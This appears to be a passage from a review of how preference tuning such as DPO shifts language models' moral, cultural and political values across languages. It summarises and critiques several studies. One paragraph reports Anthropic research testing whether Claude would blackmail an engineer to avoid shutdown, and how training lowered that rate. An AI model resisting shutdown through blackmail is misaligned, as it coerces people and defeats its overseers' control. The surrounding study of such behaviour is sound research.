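Jinnai trained three Japanese models. CALM2 (7 billion parameters) and llm-jp (13 billion) had been trained on Japanese and English text from the start, while Swallow (7 billion) was a version of Llama 2 with further training on Japanese. The table shows the share of held-out sentences each model classified correctly. For the first row, the prompt included three worked examples.

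| Training data | CALM2: JCM | CALM2: ETHICS | llm-jp: JCM | llm-jp: ETHICS | Swallow: JCM | Swallow: ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 0.556 | 0.754 | 0.429 | 0.309 | 0.568 | 0.589 |
| Japanese judgements in Japanese | 0.784 | 0.466 | 0.758 | 0.398 | 0.781 | 0.788 |
| Japanese judgements in English | 0.677 | 0.767 | 0.703 | 0.370 | 0.763 | 0.687 |
| English speakers' judgements in Japanese | 0.491 | 0.775 | 0.632 | 0.402 | 0.755 | 0.670 |
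| English speakers' judgements in English | 0.534 | 0.783 | 0.670 | 0.409 | 0.708 | 0.661 |

The JCM scores suggest that the source of the judgements matters more than their language. In all three models, Japanese judgements in English produced a better score than English speakers' judgements in Japanese. The gap is large for CALM2 (0.677 against 0.491), but the gap for Swallow (0.763 against 0.755) could easily be noise.

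Averaging gives a fairer comparison, because it uses all four training sets. Let $a$ be a model's JCM accuracy after training on a given set. The average benefit of Japanese judgements is

$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{\text{JCM}} - a_{\text{ETHICS-JA}}) + (a_{\text{JCM-EN}} - a_{\text{ETHICS}})\big]$$

and the average benefit of Japanese text is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{\text{JCM}} - a_{\text{JCM-EN}}) + (a_{\text{ETHICS-JA}} - a_{\text{ETHICS}})\big]$$

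where JCM-EN and ETHICS-JA are the translated sets. For CALM2, $J$ is 0.22 and $L$ is 0.03. For llm-jp they are 0.08 and 0.01, and for Swallow 0.04 and 0.03. So the source of the judgements mattered about seven times as much as the language in one model and about equally in another.

Even the small language effect may partly come from translation errors. In CALM2 and llm-jp, the original version of each dataset (Japanese for the Japanese judgements, English for the English speakers' judgements) gave better results than its translation. Machine translation errors would produce this pattern.

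### Where the three models disagree

Training on English speakers' judgements lowered CALM2's accuracy on JCM from 0.556 to 0.491 or 0.534, but raised llm-jp's by at least 0.20 and Swallow's by at least 0.14. If English and Japanese speakers agree about most everyday wrongs, that would explain some of the rise. Learning the task would explain some more. llm-jp started at 0.429, below the 0.5 expected from guessing between two answers, so it may often have failed to give a usable verdict, and any of the four datasets would have taught it the format.

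On ETHICS, llm-jp never scored above 0.409, so we can infer little about its morality from those scores. Swallow did best on ETHICS after training on JCM, scoring 0.788, compared with 0.661 after training on ETHICS itself. Jinnai suggests that Swallow's English background helps it generalise between languages. That could explain why training on Japanese judgements helped, but not why it helped more than training on the judgements of the people ETHICS represents. The JCM labels may be more consistent. Jinnai notes that the two datasets' workers came from different recruitment platforms, which could account for some of the results.

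The strangest result is CALM2's fall on ETHICS from 0.754 to 0.466 after training on Japanese judgements (JCM) in Japanese. Neither the judgements nor the language was enough to cause the fall alone, since training on the same judgements in English left the score at 0.767 and training on other judgements in Japanese left it at 0.775. The fall therefore doesn't establish that Japanese morality displaced English speakers' morality. Perhaps training in Japanese made CALM2 worse at judging English sentences, and training on ETHICS-like situations made up for that loss. Testing the JCM-trained model on ETHICS sentences in Japanese would help to settle this.

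Two features of the design limit what it can show about culture. The two groups judged different sentences, so a model trained on JCM had also been trained on the kind of sentence in the JCM test. A stricter experiment would have both groups judge the same sentences and test the models only on those where the groups disagreed. Jinnai also put the instruction in Japanese for both datasets, because the models couldn't follow the answer format in English. "Training in English" therefore seems to mean training on English sentences inside a Japanese exchange, which makes the contrast between languages smaller than it sounds.

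A model can also give the correct verdict for a reason that comes from another culture. When Jinnai asked the JCM-trained CALM2 to explain its answer about the firecrackers, it gave the Japanese verdict that nothing was wrong, but its reason was that people use firecrackers at traditional Chinese festivals.

### Japanese prompts and a mostly English and Spanish reward model

Developers rarely train on moral verdicts alone, so Jinnai also trained CALM2 on more typical preference data. Jinnai took prompts from English conversations in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and translated them into Japanese. CALM2 generated two answers to each prompt, and Jinnai used a public reward model to choose the better one. About 40% of the reward model's training messages were in English, 40% in Spanish and 0.4% in Japanese.

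After DPO on these pairs, CALM2's accuracy on JCM rose from 0.556 to 0.721, and its accuracy on ETHICS fell from 0.754 to 0.612. Jinnai writes in the paper's conclusion that accuracy improved on both tests, which contradicts the paper's table. When discussing the table, Jinnai acknowledges the fall and suggests that training on Japanese text had made CALM2 less fluent in English. That is plausible here, since the training answers were long and entirely in Japanese. It doesn't explain why CALM2 kept its ETHICS score after training on English speakers' verdicts in Japanese, but training on one-word verdicts may harm a model's English less.

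The rise on JCM casts some doubt on the idea that judgements have to come from Japan. CALM2 scored higher after this training (0.721) than after training on Japanese judgements in English (0.677). One reason may be that the reward model's preferences already matched much of Japanese commonsense morality. When Jinnai gave it one wrong and one acceptable JCM sentence, it scored the acceptable one higher 69.2% of the time. CALM2 also got better at following instructions in general, and its average score on a Japanese version of MT-Bench rose from 6.1 to 6.7. Still, CALM2 reached 0.784 with Japanese judgements in Japanese, and the remaining gap of 0.063 may include the cases where Japanese morality differs.

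### Preferences from native speakers

For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected preferences from people who belong to the cultures being studied. Their dataset has 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. Native speakers rated nine models' answers from 1 to 10 for how well they suited the culture. For each question, the researchers used the highest-rated answer as the chosen response and the lowest-rated as the rejected response.

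The pairs are less well controlled than Jinnai's. The nine models ranged from the small Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, so the chosen answer probably often just came from a better model.

For the test, GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a human-written reference. Its scores correlated at 0.93 with those of native speakers. The table shows the average scores before and after DPO, with each model answering in the language of the culture.

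| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

DPO raised all twelve averages, though Mistral's Japanese average hardly changed. Two other preference methods, SimPO and KTO, did about as well. Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions raised only five of the twelve and lowered Qwen's Chinese average from 7.29 to 5.40.

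Most of these questions test knowledge. Three of the five categories are largely factual: cultural entities such as dishes and places, everyday common sense, and literacy, which covers proverbs and slang. The other two, opinion and social norms, are closer to values. The following changes in score are averages over the four models.

| Category | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
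| Social norms | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Everyday commonsense | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Literacy | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 |

Entities gained about 0.3 on average across the three languages. Opinion and norms improved about as much as commonsense and more than literacy. Each category had only 30 test questions per language, so the small differences between categories are not very reliable.

Even CARE's opinion category is far from moral judgement. One of its questions is whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, and a good answer explains that some do and many don't. CARE leaves out controversial topics, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified, because native speakers would disagree about them. It is good evidence that native speakers' preferences help a model describe a culture, but it doesn't test whether the model's own advice changes when nobody mentions the culture.

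CARE allows a comparison between native and translated preferences because the researchers also ran DPO on UltraFeedback pairs translated into Arabic and Chinese, which are in the right language but contain no native judgements. Summed over the four models, the translated pairs produced about 75% of CARE's gain in Arabic but only about 16% in Chinese. For Llama in Arabic, they did slightly better than CARE (3.88 against 3.87). CARE had far fewer training questions in Arabic than in Chinese (644 against 1,513), which may explain part of the difference.

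Another experiment held the language fixed and changed the culture that the questions were about. The researchers trained Llama on the same number of pairs each time, either all about the local culture, all about foreign cultures, or half of each. The mixture gave the best scores on the local culture. The researchers explain the same two improvements, 4.69 to 4.87 for Chinese and 2.98 to 3.50 for Arabic, in different ways. In the introduction, they attribute them to mixing in foreign pairs, but in the account of the experiment, they attribute them to adding local pairs to foreign ones and say that the mixture then improves the scores further.

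If 4.69 is the score after training on foreign pairs alone, Llama improved from 3.78 to 4.69 on Chinese culture without training on any questions about it. Most of its gain would then have come from practice at answering cultural questions in Chinese. But the Arabic score would have fallen from 3.30 to 2.98.

Language may matter much more in pretraining. The researchers tested versions of three models that were trained further on large amounts of Japanese text. For Llama3.1-8B, this extra training raised the average score on Japanese culture from 2.63 to 5.69, and DPO on CARE then raised it to 6.01. That much Japanese text contains a lot about how people in Japan live, whereas a few hundred preference pairs can mostly bring out what a model has already learned.

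### Do trained values carry over to other languages?

Jinnai's results already include one test of transfer between languages, because some models learned Japanese judgements from English sentences and then judged sentences in Japanese. CALM2 gained 0.121 on JCM this way, compared with 0.228 from the same judgements in Japanese, so about 53% of the gain carried over. The share was 83% for llm-jp and 92% for Swallow. These percentages overstate the transfer of values, since llm-jp gained nearly as much from English speakers' judgements in English (0.241) as from Japanese ones (0.274).

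Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, tested transfer more directly by asking whether a multilingual model has one set of political opinions or a separate set for each language. Before any training, the opinions of six models differed little between English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Each model could have had one set of opinions, or separate sets that happened to agree. To find out which, they changed the models' opinions in English only and checked whether the opinions in the other languages also changed.

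They trained Phi-3.5 (a later relative of Phi-2) and Llama3.1-8B with DPO on sentences from party manifestos in seven English-speaking countries. The model had to agree or disagree with each sentence. In the left-wing version, the chosen answer was the one a left-wing person would give, and the right-wing version reversed the labels. Agreement and disagreement were the chosen answer equally often, so a model couldn't succeed just by agreeing more. The test used 239 statements from European voting advice websites, with several wordings of each.

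Opinions shifted by almost the same amount in all five languages. The right-wing training had the larger effect because both models leaned left to begin with. The only significant difference between languages was in the right-wing Llama's opinion on expanding the welfare state. When asked to write short opinionated texts instead of stating their agreement, the models fell in the expected order, but nearly all of them still leaned left. A reader of these texts would therefore notice a smaller shift than the closed questions showed.

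Training in English also reduced the share of responses with a clear verdict, especially in the other languages. The share fell from 98.1% to 86.5% in French and from 97.8% to 87.0% in Spanish, but only from 99.4% to 96.3% in English. The comparison is rough because the earlier figures cover six models and the later ones cover only the trained versions of two. Weeber and colleagues suggest that the models may sometimes have answered in English.

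Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, found the same problem across a wider range of languages. They tried to make models less biased and less toxic using only English data, then tested them in up to 20 languages. DPO also reduced toxicity in languages other than English, and the reduction was greater in languages with a larger share of the pretraining data. However, the models often wrote less fluently and answered in the wrong language more often. In one example, a model that had given a toxic reply to a German prompt gave a non-toxic reply after training, but in another language.

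Avoiding insults is something most cultures agree on, and the five languages in the political study belong to countries with similar politics. Evidence from more distant languages is thinner, and most of it comes from other training methods:

| Study | Training | Result in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| *Helpfulness Hurts* | English supervised fine-tuning on general helpfulness data | Weakened compassion in other languages as well, including Arabic, Chinese and Hindi |
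| *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* | English fine-tuning toward the survey answers of several cultures | Answers also moved closer to the surveys in those cultures' languages |
| *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* | DPO toward a habit of asking questions | Held up in Spanish and English, decayed severely in more distant languages |

*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) is a warning, because nobody intended the change and the training data contained no other language. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) is the most encouraging for value tuning. Qwen2.5-7B did not improve in English but became 1.43% more accurate in the target languages. *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (2026) is the only one of the three that used DPO, but asking questions is a conversational habit, which may carry over differently from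 a stance.

In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found that the gains from training in one language did not carry over to others along cultural lines. They trained Qwen3-4B to reason about moral dilemmas in one language at a time, using the model's own correct answers rather than DPO, and tested it in six languages. Korean and Hindi share a basic word order, and training in either one improved the other by 2.1 points. Chinese and Korean are culturally similar, but training in Chinese improved Korean by only 0.8 points, and training in Korean lowered Chinese by 0.4.

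Six languages are too few to show that grammar is the reason. The model also had to judge what a described character would consider right, which tests its reasoning more than its own values. But the result suggests that cultural closeness poorly predicts where a change will spread.

### Training in one language and deploying in another

A company might train an assistant on Chinese preference pairs that put family duty first, but want its English answers to stay the same. Judging by the evidence from political opinions, the English answers may well change too. Weeber and colleagues conclude that building a separate dataset for each language in isolation isn't enough. But they trained only in English, which dominates most models' pretraining, so a change that starts in Chinese may spread less.

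The company could add English pairs in which the chosen answer is the one the assistant already gives. For the question about the ill father, the Chinese pair would favour staying with him, and the English pair would favour the assistant's original advice. None of the experiments above tried this, but Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, did something related with factual questions. They trained models to give the same answer in every language, with a setting that controls which language's answers should change. When they set it to preserve the English answers, training still changed 18.7% of a model's answers in English, compared with 54.2% in Swahili. The extra English pairs might therefore reduce the spread without stopping it.

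The researchers mainly want models to answer consistently across languages, which is the opposite of the company's goal. Consistency helps with questions about anatomy, but they warn that enforcing it too strictly could erase legitimate differences between cultures. Ordinary DPO also makes answers more consistent. When they used it to train five models on correct answers in twelve languages, consistency between languages rose by 1.3 to 12.3 points.

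A developer who wants the new values in every language has an easier task. Training in English might be enough for languages that are well represented in pretraining, and adding preference pairs in the other languages should help keep replies in the right language. Zhang and colleagues used multilingual DPO to improve general answer quality in all seven languages they trained on. Xu and colleagues also report that activation steering toward Chinese social values, which involves no retraining, transfers between languages.

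In either case, the developer has to test every language before and after training. Otherwise a gap between languages that existed before training, like those *GYROval* (2026) found across eleven models, could look like a failure of transfer. The tests should also count unclear answers and replies in the wrong language, because a stance score based only on valid answers leaves them out.

Giving a model different values for each language would not distinguish between cultures that share a language. People in Mexico City and Madrid both write in Spanish, and many people in Lagos and Mumbai use English. If an assistant's values depended on the language of the question, someone in Mumbai asking in English about an arranged marriage would get an answer based on values meant for people in London.

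## How far values move and what limits the movement

DPO shifted the political opinions of Phi-3.5 and Llama in five languages at once, yet nearly all of the trained models still leaned left when they wrote freely. To find out what determines how far a model's values move, Bhatia and colleagues trained four models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion) with supervised fine-tuning and then preference tuning, and measured their stances at regular intervals. None of the training data represented a particular culture, but the limits they found should apply to cultural values too.

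### Measuring the drift

The test questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chatbots. Bhatia and colleagues grouped the prompts by subject, kept 11 topics on which people disagree, including abortion, immigration, the death penalty, religion and family, and drew 50 questions on each, 550 in all. A model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the stance probabilities of each answer. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these estimates and found 92% agreement.

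Two measures describe how a model's average stance probabilities on a topic, $v(T)$, change. Drift magnitude is the change in one stance $s$ over a stage of training:

$$M_s(T) = v_{\text{end}}(T)_s - v_{\text{start}}(T)_s$$

A model that supports immigration with probability 0.20 before training and 0.73 afterwards has a drift magnitude of +0.53 for support. Drift time is the fraction of the training steps that a stance needs to get close to its highest or lowest value:

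$$\eta_s(T) = \frac{\text{steps until } v(T)_s \text{ is within the 95\% confidence interval of its extreme}}{\text{total steps}}$$

With only 50 questions per topic, changes of a few hundredths mean little.

### Ordinary preference data

Supervised fine-tuning moved stances far and quickly. After training on WildChat, the smaller Llama's probability of a neutral answer on abortion rose by 0.73. About 63% of the relevant WildChat conversations are neutral, probably because the chatbot in them was GPT-3.5, whose answers often took no side. Alpaca's relevant examples are mostly supportive (62%), as are the models trained on it. Most drift times were 0.09, but the researchers saved their first checkpoint at roughly that point, so the true figure may be lower.

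They then continued training on UltraFeedback and on HH-RLHF, another widely used preference dataset, with about 61,000 pairs from each. The table gives the drift after UltraFeedback, apparently for the same small Llama that had trained on WildChat. | Method and stance | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, support | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| DPO, neutral | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
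| DPO, oppose | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| PPO, support | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.20 |
| PPO, neutral | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| PPO, oppose | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| SimPO, support | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| SimPO, neutral | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.24 |
| SimPO, oppose | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of preference tuning as minimal to no drift. That is fair for abortion, where preference tuning reversed at most 0.13 of the 0.73 that fine-tuning had added to the share of neutral answers. It is less fair for climate change, where fine-tuning on WildChat had raised the neutral share by 0.25 and SimPO on ordinary data then lowered it by 0.24. DPO had a smaller effect, lowering the neutral share by 0.10 to 0.13 on every topic.

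### The value gap

Their explanation for the small changes is that the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets express nearly the same values. They measure this value gap by classifying both answers in a pair and taking the distance between the two sets of stance probabilities:

$$g = \sqrt{\sum_{s}\big(p(s \mid x, y_w, T) - p(s \mid x, y_l, T)\big)^2}$$

Suppose the chosen answer gets 0.80 for support, 0.15 for neutral and 0.05 for oppose, and the rejected answer gets 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The gap is 0.12. The maximum gap is 1.41, when one answer is all support and the other all opposition. In both ordinary datasets most pairs have a gap close to zero, and the answers often differ only in style or tone.

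A large gap isn't enough to move a model, though, because the distance has no direction. If every pair in a dataset sets a supportive answer against an opposed one, but the supportive answer is chosen only half the time, every pair has the maximum gap and the pairs cancel out. The effect of DPO should depend on the average signed difference between chosen and rejected answers, so anyone auditing a dataset for hidden values would do better to compute that. The distance from support is also the same for a neutral answer as for an opposed one.

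In another model family, ordinary preference data can have a clear effect when the differences between preferred and rejected responses are consistent. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) found that safety-related values in the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during DPO. The changes during DPO could be predicted before any training from the model's internal activity on the preference data, with a rank correlation of 0.741. According to MATS, a research programme in AI alignment, most of the change came from Olmo refusing requests less often. This may be a simpler change than it appears, because a drop in refusals can look like a change in many values at once.

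### Pairs with opposed stances

To test the value gap directly, Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 preference pairs with opposed stances. They searched the two ordinary datasets for prompts on their 11 topics and had Qwen2.5-72B answer each prompt twice, once with instructions to express strong support and once with instructions to express strong opposition. In one set of runs the supportive answer was always the chosen one, and in the other set the labels were reversed.

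The new data differed from UltraFeedback in more than the gap. Every pair concerned one of the tested topics, whereas most of UltraFeedback is about other things, and the labels always favoured the same side. So the experiment shows that one-sided pairs about the tested topics can move a model's stances, but not how much of the movement comes from the gap.

DPO now had a large effect. In the small Llama fine-tuned on WildChat, support for immigration rose by 0.53 when the model was trained to prefer supportive answers. For the reversed labels, the main text mistakenly describes a change of 0.46 as a change in support. The full results in the appendix show that opposition rose by 0.46, while support fell by 0.06 and neutral answers by 0.40.

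Almost all of Llama's extra support for immigration after DPO came from a drop in neutral answers (0.51 of the 0.53), even though the pairs contain no deliberately neutral answers. Before DPO, its sample answer on abortion began by explaining that an AI language model has no personal opinions. Afterwards it began "As an AI, I support the right to access safe, legal" healthcare. Users do read something different, but the change is in part about whether the model takes a side at all, similar to Olmo's drop in refusals. The reversed labels are the better test of whether DPO can change which side a model takes.

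The two model families differ on that test. The paper concludes that DPO strongly amplifies a stance the starting model already leans toward, but moves the model only partway toward a stance it rarely takes. Each number in the table is the rise in the stance that the training favoured, averaged over all 11 topics from the appendix figures.

| Starting model | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
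|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B after WildChat | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3B after WildChat | Oppose | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 4B after WildChat | Support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 4B after WildChat | Oppose | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| After Alpaca | Support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| After Alpaca | Oppose | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

Qwen's results fit the conclusion well. On immigration, its support rose by 0.56 after training toward support, while its opposition rose by only 0.16 after training toward opposition. On climate change, training toward opposition mostly turned supportive answers into neutral ones (support −0.37, neutral +0.28, oppose +0.08). For Llama, however, DPO toward opposition moved the average stance slightly further than DPO toward support. Its opposition on abortion rose by 0.90, so almost all its answers were opposed, and the shift was too large to call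 partial.

In the appendix, the drift magnitudes after training on Alpaca are identical for Llama and Qwen in every cell. Two different models would not produce identical values, so one set must be a copying mistake, and the Alpaca rows describe one model at most.

Some of the stance labels are also ambiguous, which matters for cultural values. For the family topic, the "oppose" instruction was to favour traditional families and reject other arrangements. But GPT-4o judged answers against the topic "family and relationship values", and could easily have counted praise for the traditional family as support. This may be why training Llama toward the opposed side raised both support, by 0.18, and opposition, by 0.20. Similarly, training Llama on answers that opposed racism raised its measured support for the topic by 0.18, presumably because GPT-4o counted some anti-racist answers as supportive.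 Anyone measuring a shift toward a value such as filial duty would need to name the exact position instead of the general subject.

(The list of instructions also gives "support climate change action" for both sides of the climate topic. This is probably a misprint, since the published sample answers on climate do disagree.)

### Why the starting point matters

Bhatia and colleagues offer two explanations based on DPO's loss, and neither fits the formula.

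In the objective behind DPO, $\beta$ multiplies the penalty for leaving the reference model, so a smaller $\beta$ should allow more drift. The paper states the opposite for DPO, on the grounds that a smaller $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model, although a paragraph earlier it states that a smaller $\beta$ allows more drift in PPO. It cites an experiment in the appendix as confirmation for DPO, but the appendix only plots the support share on three topics, without giving numbers or commenting on the direction.

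If drift really did shrink at low $\beta$, the most likely reason would be that the model's writing got worse. A very weak penalty can cause this, as may have happened to Phi-2 at $\beta = 0.01$, and GPT-4o would probably classify muddled text as neutral. Until someone publishes the numbers, it is safer to assume that a lower $\beta$ allows more drift, as the objective implies.

Their other explanation is that the gradient is strongest when the starting model already gives the chosen answer a high probability. But every pair starts with the same weight of 0.5 in DPO's gradient. The rest of the gradient doesn't favour probable answers either. If the two answers are single tokens with raw scores $z_w$ and $z_l$, then

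$$\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) = z_w - z_l$$

The gradient with respect to the scores is +1 for the chosen token and −1 for the rejected one, however probable either was.

The dependence on the starting point is better explained by the fact that DPO multiplies odds. If $p$ is the probability of the favoured stance, a small change in its log-odds changes the probability by

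$$dp \approx p\,(1-p)\; d\!\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a stance the model takes half the time and 0.0475 for one it takes 5% of the time. A gradient of the same strength therefore produces about five times as much visible change in the first case.

This account can also explain the Llama results, which a stronger gradient can't. Suppose a hypothetical model supports something with probability 0.30 and opposes it with probability 0.05, and training multiplies the odds of the favoured stance.

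| Odds multiplied by | Support, from 0.30 | Oppose, from 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 (+0.51) | 0.34 (+0.29) |
| 200 | 0.99 (+0.69) | 0.91 (+0.86) |

With the smaller multiplier, the stance that was already common gains more, as in Qwen. When the multiplier is larger, both stances end up near 1, so the rare stance gains more because it started lower, as in Llama's answers on abortion. The same ceiling may have limited the model that started from Alpaca. It was already fairly supportive, and DPO raised its support by only 0.11 on average but its opposition by 0.27.

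This account is simplified because it groups all other answers together, whereas the loss compares only the two sides and lets the probability of neutral answers rise or fall. Still, it suggests that drift magnitude is a poor way to compare topics. Moves from 0.01 to 0.31 and from 0.50 to 0.80 both count as +0.30, but the first multiplies the odds by about 44 and the second by 4. A developer who records each topic's starting probability can report both the drift and the change in odds.

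Low starting probabilities also don't make a shift slow. Llama's support for immigration needed 45% of the DPO training to approach its peak, while stances needed 9% of the fine-tuning on WildChat. But the DPO run had roughly 890 steps and the WildChat run roughly 6,000, so the shifts took about 400 and 500 steps respectively.

### Why PPO barely moved

When applied after WildChat training, PPO hardly changed either model, even with the opposed pairs. Llama's support for immigration rose by 0.00 in one condition, and its opposition rose by 0.08 in the other. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's penalty for leaving the reference model. But DPO has the same penalty, and on paper PPO's was weaker, with a coefficient of 0.05 compared with DPO's $\beta$ of 0.1.

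The learning rate is a more obvious possible explanation for the difference between the methods. It was $10^{-5}$ for DPO, 20 times the $5 \times 10^{-7}$ used for PPO and SimPO. Earlier work recommends these settings for each method, so the comparison is a reasonable guide to what a developer would get by following common practice, but it doesn't show that the algorithms themselves affect values so differently.

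PPO also moved values in the Alpaca results, where it raised opposition by 0.36 on average, more than DPO did, and by as much as 0.54 on economic and social policy. The starting model may matter because PPO learns only from answers the model writes during training. A model trained on WildChat writes mostly neutral answers on topics like abortion, so the reward model rarely scores a clearly supportive or opposed one, whereas a model trained on Alpaca takes sides far more often. If that is right, PPO depends on the starting model even more than DPO does, because DPO also trains on answers that the model would never have written.

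### MVPBench

*MVPBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which uses a much larger dataset, seems at first to show that DPO aligns models with people all over the world. Its 24,020 questions are based on the stated preferences of 1,500 PRISM participants in 75 countries. GPT-4o wrote each question, along with one answer that suits the participant's preferences and one that goes against them. The researchers then used DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ to train four versions of Llama 2, an older open model. They reduced the computation needed by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

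| Model | Pair preference | Close match to preferred answer | Pair preference, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.1% → 99.6% | 5.9% → 26.6% | 50.5% → 54.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 47.9% → 99.6% | 6.0% → 31.1% | 51.6% → 56.0% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 49.9% → 99.6% | 13.8% → 20.0% | 50.7% → 52.9% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 49.5% → 99.7% | 23.7% → 27.8% | 51.0% → 55.0% |

The jump to 99.6% is less impressive than it looks, because the score counts a pair as a success if the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the other answer is even slightly larger than in the reference model. This is equivalent to DPO's $\Delta_\theta$ being above zero, which is what the loss rewards. The starting figures near 50% are also odd. Before DPO training, a model is identical to its reference, so it should score zero by this definition. Rounding errors would give about half, but whatever the cause,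 these figures are little evidence of how well the models suited anyone before training.

The second score is the share of questions on which the model's own answer closely resembles the preferred one, as measured with a text embedding. This comes closer to what a user would notice. After training, the share was still less than a third for every model. On a separate dataset about general answer quality, the gains were only 2 to 5 points.

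Liang and colleagues don't break these results down by country, so it is unclear whether DPO worked as well for participants in Kenya as for those in Ireland. Their country figures are for GPT-4o, Doubao and DeepSeek without DPO, and another model judged the answers. GPT-4o's answers suited participants' preferences in 97.2% of cases in Turkey, 5.6% in Brazil and none in Honduras. Gaps this wide are unlikely to reflect real cultural differences. The study averaged 20 participants per country, and surely had far fewer in some, so one person's preferences can decide a country's score.

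The "values" in MVPBench are creativity, fluency, factuality, diversity, safety, personalisation and helpfulness, which describe what people want from a chatbot. Someone in Seoul and someone in Nairobi may both want factual answers but disagree about arranged marriage. The models also received the participant's profile with every question, so the benchmark tests how well they tailor answers to a described user, and their default values could stay the same.

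### Beyond the training questions

A developer who trains a model to put parents first wants the change to extend beyond questions like the one about the ill father. Bhatia and colleagues tested DPO on new questions, but these came from the same 11 topics as the training pairs and had the same form, a person asking for a view. The results therefore don't show whether the model would give family more weight when helping a manager plan a week or writing a story about two sisters. The weak gains on MVPBench's outside dataset suggest that learning to rank one kind of pair may not generalise far.

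The best evidence on wider situations comes from safety training at Anthropic, mostly with supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses fictional dilemmas to test whether Claude, acting on its own, will do something wrong to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%.

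Training on better answers to the same kind of scenario helped much more. The researchers gave a model instructions about ethics while it generated the answers, then removed the instructions before training, much as one would when making opposed preference pairs. These answers more often explained why the wrong action was wrong. Training on the best set reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the test to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader audit of other situations, so the low test score was partly misleading.

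Training data that looked quite unlike the test carried over best. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so Claude has nothing to gain and takes no action itself. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on the 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the model also did better in the audit. The quality of the reasoning seems to have been essential. The rate of misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

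This is encouraging for value tuning in one respect, because most cultural preference pairs contain advice on dilemmas. It also suggests that a chosen answer should both recommend staying with the father and give the reason. The comparison is limited because Claude had already learned a great deal about not blackmailing people, and the advice probably drew on that. A small model trained mainly on English text may have no comparable understanding of filial duty.

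A model's earlier training can determine which value it learns from a given set of examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before ordinary alignment training. Models with identical alignment training could learn different values, depending on the documents. If the chosen answer in a preference pair is to stay with an ill father, one model might learn a duty to parents and another might learn kindness to anyone who is sick. The two would agree on every question like the training pair but differ when a parent is healthy but demanding.

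Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement without figures, but Anthropic has far more data and computing power than any of the cultural experiments had.

The political study is still the closest to a direct test for DPO, and in it opinions shifted less in free writing than on closed questions. Similar tests for cultural values could use the same pairs about family duty and compare how often parents appear in the model's stories, schedules and budgets before and after training.

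## Measuring the shift against what people in the culture say

To find out whether a model trained toward Chinese values has come closer to people in China, researchers have to compare its answers with theirs. Stance scores show only whether training changed the model's positions, and embedding distances show only whether its answers came to resemble those of other models. For the comparison with people, researchers mostly use large surveys such as the World Values Survey (WVS), which has more than 1,000 respondents per country, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025).

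### From repeated answers to a distance

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Give the model a survey question with the same answer options that people had.
2. Repeat the question many times, since the model may choose a different option each time.
3. Work out the share of answers for each option. These shares are the model's distribution.
4. Compute the distance between this distribution and the one for a country's respondents.

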